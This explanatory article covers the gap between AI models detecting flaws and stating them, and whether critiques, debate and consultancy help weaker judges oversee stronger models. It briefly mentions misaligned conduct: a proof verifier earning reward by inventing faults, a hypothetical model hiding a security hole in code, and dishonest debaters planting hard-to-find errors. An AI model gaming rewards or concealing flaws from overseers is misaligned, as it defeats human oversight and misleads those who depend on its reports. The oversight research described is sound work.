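# When AI models detect a flaw they cannot state, and whether multi-round debate helps them state it

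## What does it mean to detect a flaw without being able to state it?

AI language models can grade answers as well as write them. When asked whether a proof, a summary or a piece of code contains a mistake, a model can answer yes or no, or give a score. When asked what the mistake is, it may answer vaguely or describe a fault that does not exist, even if it was right that there was a mistake. This shortfall is called the discriminator-critique gap. A discriminator is a model that scores answers as good or flawed without giving reasons, and a critique is a statement in words of a supposed flaw. The gap is how much better a model is at scoring answers than at stating their flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) first measured it, on summaries and small puzzles, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

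People have this gap too. Saunders and colleagues compare it with telling cats from dogs, which anyone can do at a glance, though hardly anyone can explain why a particular photo shows a cat and not a dog. Someone may likewise know how to smile for a camera but have trouble saying why another person's smile looks false. Such judgments rest on many weak cues at once, and can be right most of the time even if no one can justify them. Saunders and colleagues doubt that the gap closes completely even for mathematical proofs, where every step can be inspected.

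### One wrong product

"Stating a flaw" can mean several different things, which an example of multiplication by hand helps distinguish. Suppose somebody multiplies 347 by 286 and gets 99,342. The right answer is 99,242. A test called casting out nines can expose the mistake without redoing the multiplication. It adds up the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit is left. 347 gives 14 and then 5, and 286 gives 16 and then 7. Five times seven is 35, which reduces to 8, so the correct product must also reduce to 8. The digits of 99,342 add up to 27, which reduces to 9, so that product is wrong.

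This is **detection**, a verdict or score indicating that something is wrong but not what. The mismatch between 8 and 9 doesn't show which digit is wrong. The test can also miss errors. For example, 99,422 has two digits of the true answer swapped, but it still reduces to 8 and passes.

To go further, the checker needs the working:

- 347 × 6 = 2,082
- 347 × 80 = 27,860
- 347 × 200 = 69,400

**Location** means pointing to the step, line or sentence that is wrong, which here is the middle line. Casting out nines can find it if the checker tests each line separately. 347 × 80 should reduce to 4, but 27,860 reduces to 5, while the other two lines pass. So a test that only shows whether the whole is wrong can also locate the error once somebody has divided the whole into parts. The hope is that several rounds of debate will help in much the same way. If the page shows only the final product,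 the test can't locate the error because there are no separate lines to check.

**Specification** means saying which part is wrong and why, precisely enough for someone else to check. In this case, it means saying that eight sevens are 56, so the writer should have put down 6 and carried 5. The writer carried 6, which made the answer 27,860 instead of 27,760.

A **witness** is a concrete item that someone can check to prove the flaw exists. For a wrong answer to 80 × 347, it could be a short calculation. 80 × 350 is 28,000, and subtracting 80 × 3, or 240, leaves 27,760. Someone who never learned to carry digits can follow this. A witness might also be a counterexample to a general claim or an input that crashes a program.

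These do not form a strict order. An input that crashes a program proves the program is faulty but may not show which line is at fault, and a reader can identify a bad sentence without being able to say what is wrong with it. Casting out nines provides a witness against the product as a whole if the checker shows the digit sums, but only a bare verdict if the checker just says "wrong". A discriminator's score is also a bare verdict, because it comes with no working that a reader could repeat.

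Researchers score detecting a flaw separately from identifying it. *FaithSieve* (2026), a study of how to grade mathematical proofs, reports "binary accuracy" for telling valid proofs from invalid ones and "exact accuracy" for also locating the first step that fails. In the puzzles that Saunders and colleagues used, a critique of a wrong sum had to name a wrong digit and give its correct value. In a logic puzzle, where the answer assigns true or false to each variable in a list of conditions, the critique had to name a condition that the assignment breaks, which anyone can confirm by looking up the values.

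A flaw is hardest to locate when it is a missing step. *Critical or Compliant* (2025) tested people and models on flawed chains of reasoning and found that both had the most difficulty detecting omissions. Unlike a contradiction, an omission isn't on the page, so the best a critic can do is identify the gap between two lines and say what belongs there.

A model can correctly judge that a derivation is flawed and still explain the flaw wrongly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) includes a test of 200 short algebraic derivations, 97 of them with a single planted error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99% on verdicts alone, but 71% when every detail of its explanations also had to be right. Most of that drop came from the correct derivations, because the strict marking also required a line-by-line justification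 of those, which alone lowered the score to 74%. The other three points represent about six flawed derivations that the model rejected but explained wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost seven points in this way and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost none. OpenAI's older and smaller o3-mini lost 27, or more than half of all the flawed derivations in the test. Each step was simple enough for a strong model to recompute, so this is close to the easiest case for stating a flaw.

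### Why a model may stay silent

A model that gives the right verdict and no usable critique may be in one of three quite different situations. (To say that a model "knows" something is shorthand: the information affects its outputs.)

A model that detects a flaw may not know where it is. The person with only the digit sums of 99,342 is in this position, and questioning them won't reveal the faulty line. Similarly, a model may doubt a proof because its conclusion conflicts with other things the model has learned, even though every line looks fine. *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the researchers' own account, describes an experiment with human debaters in which dishonest debaters could often deliberately build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

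A model may have identified what is wrong but lack words for it that the judge would understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, and sees the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. For example, a model might reject a drug design because of a pattern across thousands of measurements for which chemistry has no term. It could even point to the relevant part of the molecule and still be unable to state the flaw. Saunders and colleagues concede that research on critiques does not address flaws a model cannot put into words, and that this may be a core difficulty of aligning AI.

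A model may also fail to state a flaw because it was never rewarded for doing so. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier, a model that grades proofs and lists their faults. Its initial training rewarded scores that matched those of human experts but did not directly supervise the list. The verifier could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing faults. To fix this, the developers added meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported faults exist and justify the score.

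That remedy suits the third situation and does little for the other two. A model that does not know where the flaw is has to search for it, by taking more time, checking smaller pieces or using a tool to recompute the steps. If the problem is vocabulary, the model needs a translation or, failing that, a consequence of the flaw that the judge can check without understanding the flaw itself. Rewarding either model just for producing critiques would probably lead to fluent, made-up ones, because those are easier to produce than real ones.

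The three are hard to tell apart from the outside. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary of the work by Saunders and colleagues, models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". This wording leaves open whether the models are unable to state those problems or just don't. One way to investigate is to change what the model has to report and see whether it then reports the flaw.

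Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, tested models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, with one version of each valid and the other physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push but cannot pull. The loads imply that its left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm *downward*. Models had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent Anthropic models together marked 12 of 90 impossible problems "solved", though all 12 replies stated the flaw in their text. In 11 of them, the model had repaired the problem and answered the repaired version. This is the reverse of detecting a flaw without being able to state it, because the models stated the flaw but left it out of their verdict, where anyone reading only the status would have missed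 it.

The researchers then retested four models, letting them mark a problem as "flawed" and asking them to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, so the original response format had caused part of their apparent failure to notice flaws. However, three models also solved fewer of the valid problems. Some failures were misjudgments. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, Sonnet 5, an earlier model, ran the check that revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

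### Why a weaker overseer needs more than a verdict

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the problem of reliably supervising AI systems whose abilities may exceed those of their evaluators. The evaluator, usually called the judge, is the person or weaker model that decides whether to accept an answer. A judge may be less able than the system it evaluates, or may only have less information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) deliberately creates the second situation by asking judges about a story that only the models being judged can read.

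Suppose a judge receives a proof she cannot follow, and a second model calls it "flawed" without saying why. She now has two claims she cannot check, the proof and the verdict. If the verdict is mistaken or meant to mislead her, she cannot tell. Stating the flaw would make her task easier, just as confirming that a particular line of code contains a bug is much easier than finding the bug.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a user who has an argument from a model that she could not have produced herself. They argue that she should accept the model's claim only on the basis of checks she can carry out, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model responds. Their example is a conference organizer looking for clashes in a long schedule. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement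 at random has a one in a hundred chance of exposing the clash, and she would have to check 95 different requirements to be 95% sure of catching it. If she is told which two talks need the same speaker at ten o'clock, she only has to compare those two.

A critic is a model asked to point out flaws in another model's answer or in its own. Critics already help people with modest tasks. OpenAI reports that when people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, readers found it 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with model-written critiques. A critic does not need to be stronger than the model it criticizes. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes using the weaker model as critic, arguing that it can give useful criticism of work it could neither do nor grade.

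In a discussion they label speculative, Saunders and colleagues consider why developers might want critiques when they could train on an accurate discriminator's verdicts. Their best argument concerns flaws that nobody has noticed yet. If no human knows about a common type of security hole, people labelling code as safe or unsafe will mark the affected programs safe, and a discriminator trained on those labels will learn to do the same. A critic could still point out the hole, and a programmer who would never have found it could confirm that it is real. This argument works only for flaws the critic can explain, so it makes the discriminator-critique gap more important. They also worry that developers would have little insight into how a system trained purely on verdicts behaves on new kinds of task, where the true outcome is slow or expensive to observe.

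The research repeatedly uses two procedures to help a judge. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer unopposed, and the judge may ask it questions. Khan and colleagues assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't use its confidence as evidence that the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, with one user questioning one model about its own answer.

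In debate, two models argue before a judge over one or more rounds. Often each defends a different answer to the same question. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model instead proposes an answer and the other critiques it. Consultancy in that setup is the same procedure without the critic. Both forms of debate give the opponent of a wrong answer an incentive to look for the flaw and explain it in terms the judge can follow. This incentive matters most directly for a model that was never rewarded for pointing out flaws. A debater with only the equivalent of a digit sum, which can show that an answer is wrong but not where, has the same incentive but must still find the faulty line.

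## How was the gap between detecting and stating flaws first measured?

A model's skill at giving verdicts is hard to compare directly with its skill at writing critiques, because a verdict is a yes or a no and a critique is a sentence. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to a question, then used either its verdicts or its critiques to choose between them. If the verdicts led to better choices, they seemed to reflect something that the critiques left out.

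### One model that answers, judges and criticizes

The main task was topic-based summarization, in which the model reads a passage and summarizes one aspect of it. OpenAI's contractors, called labelers, wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the question asks for the story's setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom, but the critique points out that the setting is a video game, which is clear from the passage's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

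For each answer, labelers said whether it had any flaws and, if so, wrote critiques of them. They also judged whether critiques written by the model were valid and helpful. The researchers then trained a single model to do all these tasks and to write the summaries. Using one model matters for the comparison because, if a stronger model had given the verdicts, a gap between the verdicts and the critiques might only have reflected that model's greater knowledge.

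The verdict and the critique share a prompt, which asks the model to say whether there are any critiques of the answer and, if so, to write one. In training, a "Yes" is followed by a critique. To get a verdict, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", which produced a score between 0 and 1. To get a critique, they started the reply with "Yes", so the model had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect.

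Saunders and colleagues did this with five models of different ability. All five learned by imitating what labelers had written, and none received a reward for finding a real flaw. They acknowledge that a model trained this way is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written.

Summaries have no answer key, so the researchers added four synthetic tasks in which a short program could check both the answers and the critiques. The tasks were adding two six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, answering multiple-choice questions about a passage (from the RACE dataset), and solving 3-SAT, the logic puzzle described earlier. The program stood in for a person who can easily check a critique but would struggle to check the whole answer. For these tasks, the models trained first on 100,000 solved examples, then on 100,000 verdicts about whether an answer was correct,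 half of them for wrong answers, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers.

### Putting verdicts and critiques on one scale

The researchers defined three quantities:

- **G**, for generation, is the average quality of the model's answers with no selection.
- **D**, for discrimination, is the average quality when the model writes several answers and the researchers keep the one that its verdict scores rate best.
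- **C**, for critiquing, is the average quality when the model also writes a critique of each answer, a person or program checks the critiques, and the researchers keep the answer with the least severe valid criticism. An invalid critique counts as the least severe of all.

Choosing one answer from several in this way is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates. The main results use two candidates. The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C.

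An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good and the rest are flawed. If it writes two answers independently, both are good 36% of the time and both are flawed 16% of the time. In the other 48% of cases, one is good and one is flawed, and only then does the choice matter. If *p* is the share of good answers and *a* is the chance of picking the good one from a mixed pair, the share of good answers after selection is

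p² + 2p(1 − p)a

Suppose choosing by verdict finds the good answer in 80% of mixed pairs and choosing by critique finds it in 65%. D is then 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.8, or 74.4%, and C is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.65, or 67.2%, so the gap is 7.2 percentage points. Choosing at random would give 60%, which is G, and choosing perfectly would give 84%.

Counting correct verdicts would give a number that depends on how many answers are flawed, which varied a lot between models. A discriminator could also score well by recognizing hard questions and predicting that their answers will be bad, which it can't do when both answers are to the same question.

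The gap in the best-of-two measure depends on how many pairs are mixed. If 90% of the answers in the example were good, only 18% of pairs would be mixed, and the same verdicts and critiques would be 2.7 points apart. A small gap can therefore mean that the model rarely makes mistakes, even if it is poor at explaining them.

Labelers measured the quality of the summaries by rating them from 1 to 7, marking whether they could find any flaw, and comparing pairs directly.

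### What the comparison found

Saunders and colleagues expected D to be higher than G, because recognizing a bad answer is usually easier than writing a good one. This held except when a model could not do the task at all. They also expected D to be at least as high as C, since people can tell cats from dogs without being able to explain how. This held for only two of the five tasks.

| Task | What a valid critique identifies | D minus C |
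|---|---|---|
| Summarization | A real shortcoming of the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT | A condition that the answer breaks | Positive |
| Addition | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE questions | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |
| Alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighboring words in the wrong order | Negative |

On summaries, the gap was about the same for models of every size. On most of the synthetic tasks it may have shrunk as models grew, but on RACE the trend was the opposite. Models critiqued RACE answers almost perfectly but had more trouble knowing when to criticize. One likely reason is that a critic forced to object has few options. The published example has only two questions, so the critic has to pick one and give a different answer.

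People most often cite the constant gap on summaries, because it suggests that larger models alone won't close it. Critiques did improve with model size. Labelers rated larger models' critiques as more helpful, even when those models were criticizing their own summaries, whose flaws were harder to find. The gap stayed constant because verdicts improved at the same pace as critiques.

Even the constant gap is hard to interpret, because the larger models also wrote better summaries. Labelers judged fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries flawless, compared with over 30% of the best models'. If every summary counted as either flawless or flawed, the share of pairs with one of each would rise from about a quarter to about two fifths. The choice would matter only in those pairs, so a constant overall gap would mean that the gap between critiques and verdicts was shrinking within them.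 This affects direct comparisons between summaries less, because one flawed summary can still be better than another.

The researchers also tested whether more attempts at a critique would help. In one version, the model wrote eight critiques of each summary, and a person judged the summary by the most serious valid one. In another, the person saw only the critique that the model scored as most helpful. Both versions did better than a single critique, and showing all eight worked best. So part of the original gap came from asking only once, since the model could sometimes write a better critique than its first. However, even eight critiques seemed to do worse than the model's plain verdict.

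### Did the critiques help people find real flaws?

A critique can sound convincing without being true, so the researchers also tested whether critiques helped people find real flaws. Labelers looked for flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques written by the model. Unaided labelers found a flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Labelers who saw the critiques found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

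This could have happened because the critiques persuaded labelers to accept flaws that weren't there. To find out, Saunders and colleagues used the deliberately flawed summaries mentioned earlier. The labelers who wrote those summaries had recorded the flaws they intended, usually one per summary, and later checked whether readers had found them. The model's critiques raised readers' success rate from 27% to 45%, with a standard error of 5 points on each figure.

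The writers also judged the other flaws that readers reported. They considered 71% of these reports valid when readers had the critiques and 73% when they did not. The critiques therefore barely affected accuracy, but readers reported more flaws with them, which raised the number of valid ones from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary.

The experiment shows that the model could state real flaws that people would have missed. Even with eight critiques, though, readers missed the intended flaw more than half the time. The researchers did not check whether the model's verdicts caught the flaws that readers missed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model detected without stating it.

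### A first test of two-step debate

In an appendix to the study, the researchers tested a very simple form of debate, in which each model gets one turn, to see whether it would work better than judging answers directly. One model gives an answer, another critiques it, and a judge accepts the answer only if the critique is unhelpful.

They simulated it using their largest model and pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading. The model wrote several critiques of each summary and rated how helpful each critique was. The more helpful a summary's best critique was, the lower the summary scored. The researchers then compared how often these scores identified the honest summary with how often the model's plain verdict did.

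Writing more critiques improved the results, but they never matched the plain verdict and seemed to be leveling off below it. Saunders and colleagues concluded that a naive version of two-step debate would probably work worse on this task than training directly on human verdicts.

They gave several reasons to interpret this result cautiously. One is that the model may have scored minor complaints above serious ones, because it had learned to score whether a critique was helpful and not how severe the flaw was. A published sample from a different part of the study shows how this could happen. A summary about measures against the coronavirus mentions a Navy hospital ship. One critique is that the summary describes the ship as moving people away from infection hotspots, which is not in the article. The model gave this critique a helpfulness score of 0.78, and a complaint that the summary's last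 sentence was irrelevant 0.89. A labeler marked both as helpful, but the first flaw is clearly more serious.

Another reason is that summaries are fairly easy to judge. Labelers make careless mistakes, but a model trained on enough examples can average these out. Critiques should be more useful when people make the same mistake repeatedly, since then more examples won't help.

The researchers also suggested trying puzzles where checking a critique is easy but judging the answer is hard. In one puzzle, a player sets some switches and claims to win however an opponent sets the rest. A single winning reply by the opponent disproves the claim and is quick to check. But if the opponent has 20 switches, a judge without that reply might have to try about a million combinations.

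The test also provides little evidence about longer debates, because it left out most of what makes debate attractive. Nobody defended the answer against the critique, and the critic couldn't follow up by narrowing its complaint to something easier to check. Later experiments, including *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use much stronger models and present the arguments to a separate judge.

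### Does the gap show that models know more than they state?

A positive gap suggests that the model has information about flaws that it doesn't put into its critiques. D and C also differ in other ways, some of which make the gap look smaller and others larger.

The biggest difference is that C gets outside help, because a person or program checks every critique before it counts, while nobody checks the verdicts. On the synthetic tasks, the critic can guess at faults and the program will throw out the bad guesses, so an invented fault can never count against a correct answer.

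Suppose a critic identifies a real flaw in 30% of wrong answers and invents faults in the rest. In 30% of mixed pairs, the critic chooses correctly because it has a valid critique of the wrong answer. In the other 70%, it has no valid critique of either answer, so its choice is random and right half the time. The critic therefore picks the correct answer in 65% of mixed pairs, the same figure as in the earlier example, even though most of its critiques are wrong. To reach 80%, it would need to identify a real flaw in 60% of wrong answers.

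Saunders and colleagues suspected that this help explained the negative gaps on addition, RACE and alphabetical order, though they did not investigate further. If so, those results don't show that the models could state flaws they had failed to detect. The positive gap on 3-SAT is stronger evidence that models can detect flaws they cannot state, because verdicts did better there even though C had a perfect checker. The researchers expected this advantage to fade with larger models, since checking a critique is much easier than finding one.

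Other differences favor D. A discriminator may give the right verdict without having found any flaw. For example, it might recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to be worse. The verdict would still be useful, but there would be no hidden critique to draw out. Saunders and colleagues raised this possibility for summaries and noted that it couldn't happen on the synthetic tasks.

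The discriminator also had more examples to learn from, since the training set included 31,279 verdicts on summaries but only 15,277 critiques. It is hard to say whether this was an advantage, because a critique contains more information than a yes or no. Still, more training on critiques, or rewards for finding real flaws, might have reduced the gap.

Another problem is that labelers both trained the discriminator and measured its success. The experiment with misleading summaries showed that labelers overlook many flaws, so a discriminator could do well by learning what they tend to complain about, whether or not those complaints are right. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised a similar concern with study co-author Jan Leike in the episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

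In Leike's method, a person or model deliberately makes an answer worse, for example by adding a bug to a piece of code. The researchers train a discriminator to tell the original from the damaged version, then count how often the model's critiques mention the planted flaw. The gap is the difference between the two success rates. The method works even if nobody knows whether the original was good, as long as the change made it worse. It also avoids rewarding a critic for pointing out some other, trivial flaw.

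In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) warned that it is quite difficult to make planted flaws look natural. If they look out of place, a discriminator might learn to detect the tampering rather than the flaw itself. Several later benchmarks use planted or annotated flaws to check whether a model's critique identifies the right flaw.

Leike's case for measuring the gap also depends on the discriminator finding everything the model has detected. In the AXRP interview, he argued that this is plausible because training can adjust every part of the model at once. He gave a deliberately unrealistic illustration in which a single neuron registers whether code is bad. Each ideal example could rule out half of the remaining candidate neurons, so the number of examples needed to find the right one would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.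 For a billion neurons, about 30 would be enough.

If the discriminator finds every flaw, a small gap would be reassuring. Suppose a model hides a security hole in some code. A second copy of the model should be able to recognize the hole, and a small gap would suggest that the copy would also report it. If the gap were large, people relying on the model's critiques could miss many problems. Leike said this could happen because the model was not trying very hard to help.

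Even if the gap is real, a flaw might not stay unstated for long, because a larger model can often explain what a smaller one only detects. In 2022, larger models did write more helpful critiques. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to write many critiques and pick the best, may also help. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques helped the model rewrite its summaries better than it could without them, but only if it first chose the best of several critiques. These methods make the gap less worrying for any particular flaw, but they are less reassuring about the most capable model available, since there is no larger model to explain what it only detects.

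### Has anyone measured the gap in newer models?

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of D and C on models from 2025 or 2026. The direct evidence on whether the gap shrinks as models improve still comes from five models trained in 2022, all far weaker than current ones.

The 2022 discriminator gave a one-word verdict, but many current models reason at length before giving theirs. If that reasoning identifies the flaw, the model has already written a critique, and researchers repeating the measurement would have to decide whether to count it.

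Most later work compares verdicts with answers, the difference between D and G, and the results vary widely. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) found that models were mostly no better at picking the best of their own answers than at producing a good one. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested newer models on 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high school competition. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of the problems, but chose a correct one on only 41.9%. The shortfall was larger for the model that was better at solving the problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests verification on a range of tasks, including 3-SAT, but it too studies how well models judge solutions, not how well they explain what is wrong.

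*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) comes closer, because its models write critiques. It used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to check the work of eight others. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with the verdicts in 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's critiques. Across all eight models, agreement ranged from 88% to 96%. This suggests that weak models can usefully critique answers they couldn't have produced. But the study doesn't measure the gap either, because two models can agree that an answer is wrong without agreeing about why.

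Other research shows that models can still detect flaws better than they state them. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages and gives an example from the end of the first. The critic detected an error but gave such poor advice that the model correcting the answer got it wrong again. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reach the right answer despite mistakes inserted into their reasoning, without ever mentioning those mistakes. Neither result shows how common this is.

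### A test that could not see the flaw

Two closely related papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) show how easily such a measurement can go wrong. They examine whether a model could improve its mathematical reasoning by learning from its own judgments. This would work only if the model were better at recognizing valid reasoning than at producing it.

*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* describes a pre-registered test, in which the researchers fixed the method and the standard for success in advance. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 51 AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. The model failed every part of the test, and the researchers canceled a planned run on a larger model.

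They then tried a different measurement on models with up to 72 billion parameters. They corrupted the reasoning in worked solutions and measured the probability each model assigned to the final answer. A model that followed the reasoning should have assigned the answer a lower probability after a corrupted solution than after an intact one. The difference was close to zero for every model, and the researchers took this to show a general limit on how well such models can judge reasoning.

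A reviewer noticed that the corrupted solutions still displayed the original final answer. If a solution ended with "204", the model could see the 204 and predict it again regardless of the steps before it, so the measurement could not show whether the models were following the reasoning. This flaw affected only the second measurement and does not change the failure of the pre-registered test.

The researchers ran four new checks, which included changing the displayed answer and asking directly for a yes or no verdict. This time, the models did respond to errors in the reasoning. Another check used the model's probabilities to measure how unexpected each successive piece of text was. On every problem, a signal appeared where the researchers had inserted the error. This comes close to locating the error, but a person would have to read the signal from the probabilities because the model doesn't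 report it.

*Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?* extends these checks to eleven versions of publicly available models. All of them distinguished correct from corrupted solutions internally, but the base versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, could barely separate the two when answering yes or no. After five minutes of training on 1,000 yes-or-no examples, the Llama model began giving useful verdicts.

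These papers don't test whether the models can explain an error, but they show that a verdict can leave out information too. This matters for anyone repeating the 2022 comparison, because Saunders and colleagues trained their models on tens of thousands of verdicts before measuring D. If researchers asked a model without this training for verdicts and critiques, both might omit the same flaws the model had detected, and the gap would look small.

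## What lies behind a model's sense that something is wrong?

A verdict of "flawed" doesn't show how a model reached it. The model may have followed the argument line by line and found the mistake, in which case it should be able to point to it. It may also have solved the problem itself and got a different answer. Or the argument's answer may fit badly with other things the model has learned, or the text may be unusual in some way. Any of the last three can lead to a correct verdict without revealing the faulty step.

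### Solving the problem again

Someone who doubts that 347 × 286 is 99,342 can do the multiplication herself. If she gets 99,242 and trusts her own work, she can reject 99,342, but she still hasn't found the mistake. If she used the same method as the original, she can compare the two workings and see that they differ at 347 × 80. But if she multiplied 347 by 300 and subtracted 347 × 14, no line of her working corresponds to the faulty line.

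Language models often grade in this way. To show this, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, collected 1,001 math solutions with bad reasoning but the right final answer. A model that only compares answers will accept these. They spoiled the reasoning by deleting an essential step, shuffling the steps, removing from the problem a fact the solution relied on, or having a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, then graded the solutions from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw.

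The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When a solution had a wrong answer as well as bad reasoning, they marked it down at least 97.4% of the time. When only the reasoning was bad, the rate fell to 25% for OpenAI's o1 and 52% for GPT-5. The highest rate was 83%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A group of 195 people given an easier set of problems solved 81% of them and caught 75% of the flawed solutions with right answers.

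In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution's answer is 20 trucks, justified only by the claim that 20 is the number that fits and by invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks. In its explanation, the model worked out the missing equation and credited the solution with it.

Some of this shortfall may come from a disagreement about standards. All nine models did poorly on deleted steps, and people were close to chance. A grader who can easily fill in a missing step may not think its absence deserves a lower mark, although the instructions called for one. Many of the models also accepted shuffled steps, and a disagreement about standards is a less plausible explanation for that.

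A further experiment tested whether the final answer was driving the verdicts. The researchers took flawed solutions that four smaller models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning and its planted flaws unchanged. Each model then rejected between 50% and 87% of the solutions it had accepted. The test isn't perfectly clean, because the new answer may contradict the line before it, which a model checking each step could also notice.

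The models' written reasoning also changed. When a version of the experiment altered only their internal representation of the answer, the models became much more likely to identify and penalize flaws in the reasoning they were judging, which they had almost never done before. So a wrong answer can lead a model to look for a flaw it would otherwise overlook. However, another model classified the written reasoning, and it agreed with human labels only 74% of the time.

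The researchers also looked for signs that the models had detected flaws in solutions they nevertheless accepted. They used a **probe**, a simple classifier that makes predictions from a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and output. A probe could tell valid solutions from the flawed ones that a model rejected. But it did little better than chance on the flawed solutions that the model accepted, even when it was trained on such cases. The models therefore don't seem to have detected these flaws, at least not in a form that a simple probe could read.

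A critic can detect a flaw by solving the problem again only if it is able to solve the problem and doesn't repeat the original mistake. Comparing its own solution with the original may also help it find where the two diverge.

### Recognizing that an answer is wrong

A model can also doubt an answer without working out another one. People do this when they say the wrong name and realize at once that it isn't right, but still can't recall the correct one.

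*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) explains a language model's sense that something is wrong with two models of confidence from neuroscience. In a **first-order** model, the same signal selects an answer and determines the speaker's confidence in it. For a language model, this signal is the probability it gives to the words of its answer. If the language model always writes the most probable next word, the signal always favors what it wrote. It may be unsure of its answer, but it has no basis for concluding that the answer was wrong. In a **second-order** model, a partly separate process evaluates the completed answer. The evaluation can conflict with the choice, just as someone can realize that the name she just said is wrong.

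To find out which description fits language models, the researchers gave 7,227 trivia questions to Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. It got 75.5% of the questions right the first time. When checking, it approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors.

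The researchers tested how well two scores separated the errors the model caught from those it missed. They used AUROC, the chance that a score correctly ranks two cases, one drawn at random from each group. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probability the model had given to its own words had an AUROC of 0.48, so it was useless for predicting which wrong answers the model would reject. The confidence the model had stated beforehand had an AUROC of 0.74. This difference is hard to explain if the same signal both selects the answer and judges it.

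A probe that read the activations at the line break directly after the answer did better still, predicting which errors the model would reject with an AUROC of at least 0.89. These models process text from left to right, so those activations could not depend on the later instruction to check the answer, and the basis for the verdict was already present before that instruction.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses this signal. They scrambled the model's representation of the answer, which almost eliminated its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activations at the line break in just one layer brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing those activations from an otherwise intact network made no difference, apparently because the last word of the answer carries much of the same information.

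Rejecting a wrong answer did little to help the model find the right one. The model replaced 97% of the wrong answers it rejected, but only about a third of the replacements were correct. Its success rate was about the same on wrong answers it had approved but changed anyway. The model's stated confidence and its verdict could not predict which replacements would be correct, and a probe could do so only slightly better than chance (0.61).

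Trivia answers are only a few words long, so there is no faulty step to locate. For longer reasoning, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe identified flawed reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, while the models' stated confidence was uninformative. The probe already scored 0.79 at the first step, before any error had appeared in the text, so the signal it detected there can't point to the error and more likely reflects how hard the question is for the model. Such a signal is a good reason to check the work, but it doesn't help in deciding which line to check.

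### Noticing that something is unusual

A third possible source is a general sense of anomaly, which registers that something is out of place but not what it is. The best evidence comes from **concept injection**. Researchers record a model's activations while it reads about a concept such as bread, then subtract its activations on neutral text. The difference is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the concept. They add this vector to the model's activations while it reads a question about something else, which changes its internal processing but not the text. Finally, they ask the model whether it detects an injected "thought" and, if so, what the thought is about.

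Jack Lindsey introduced this test in 2025. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

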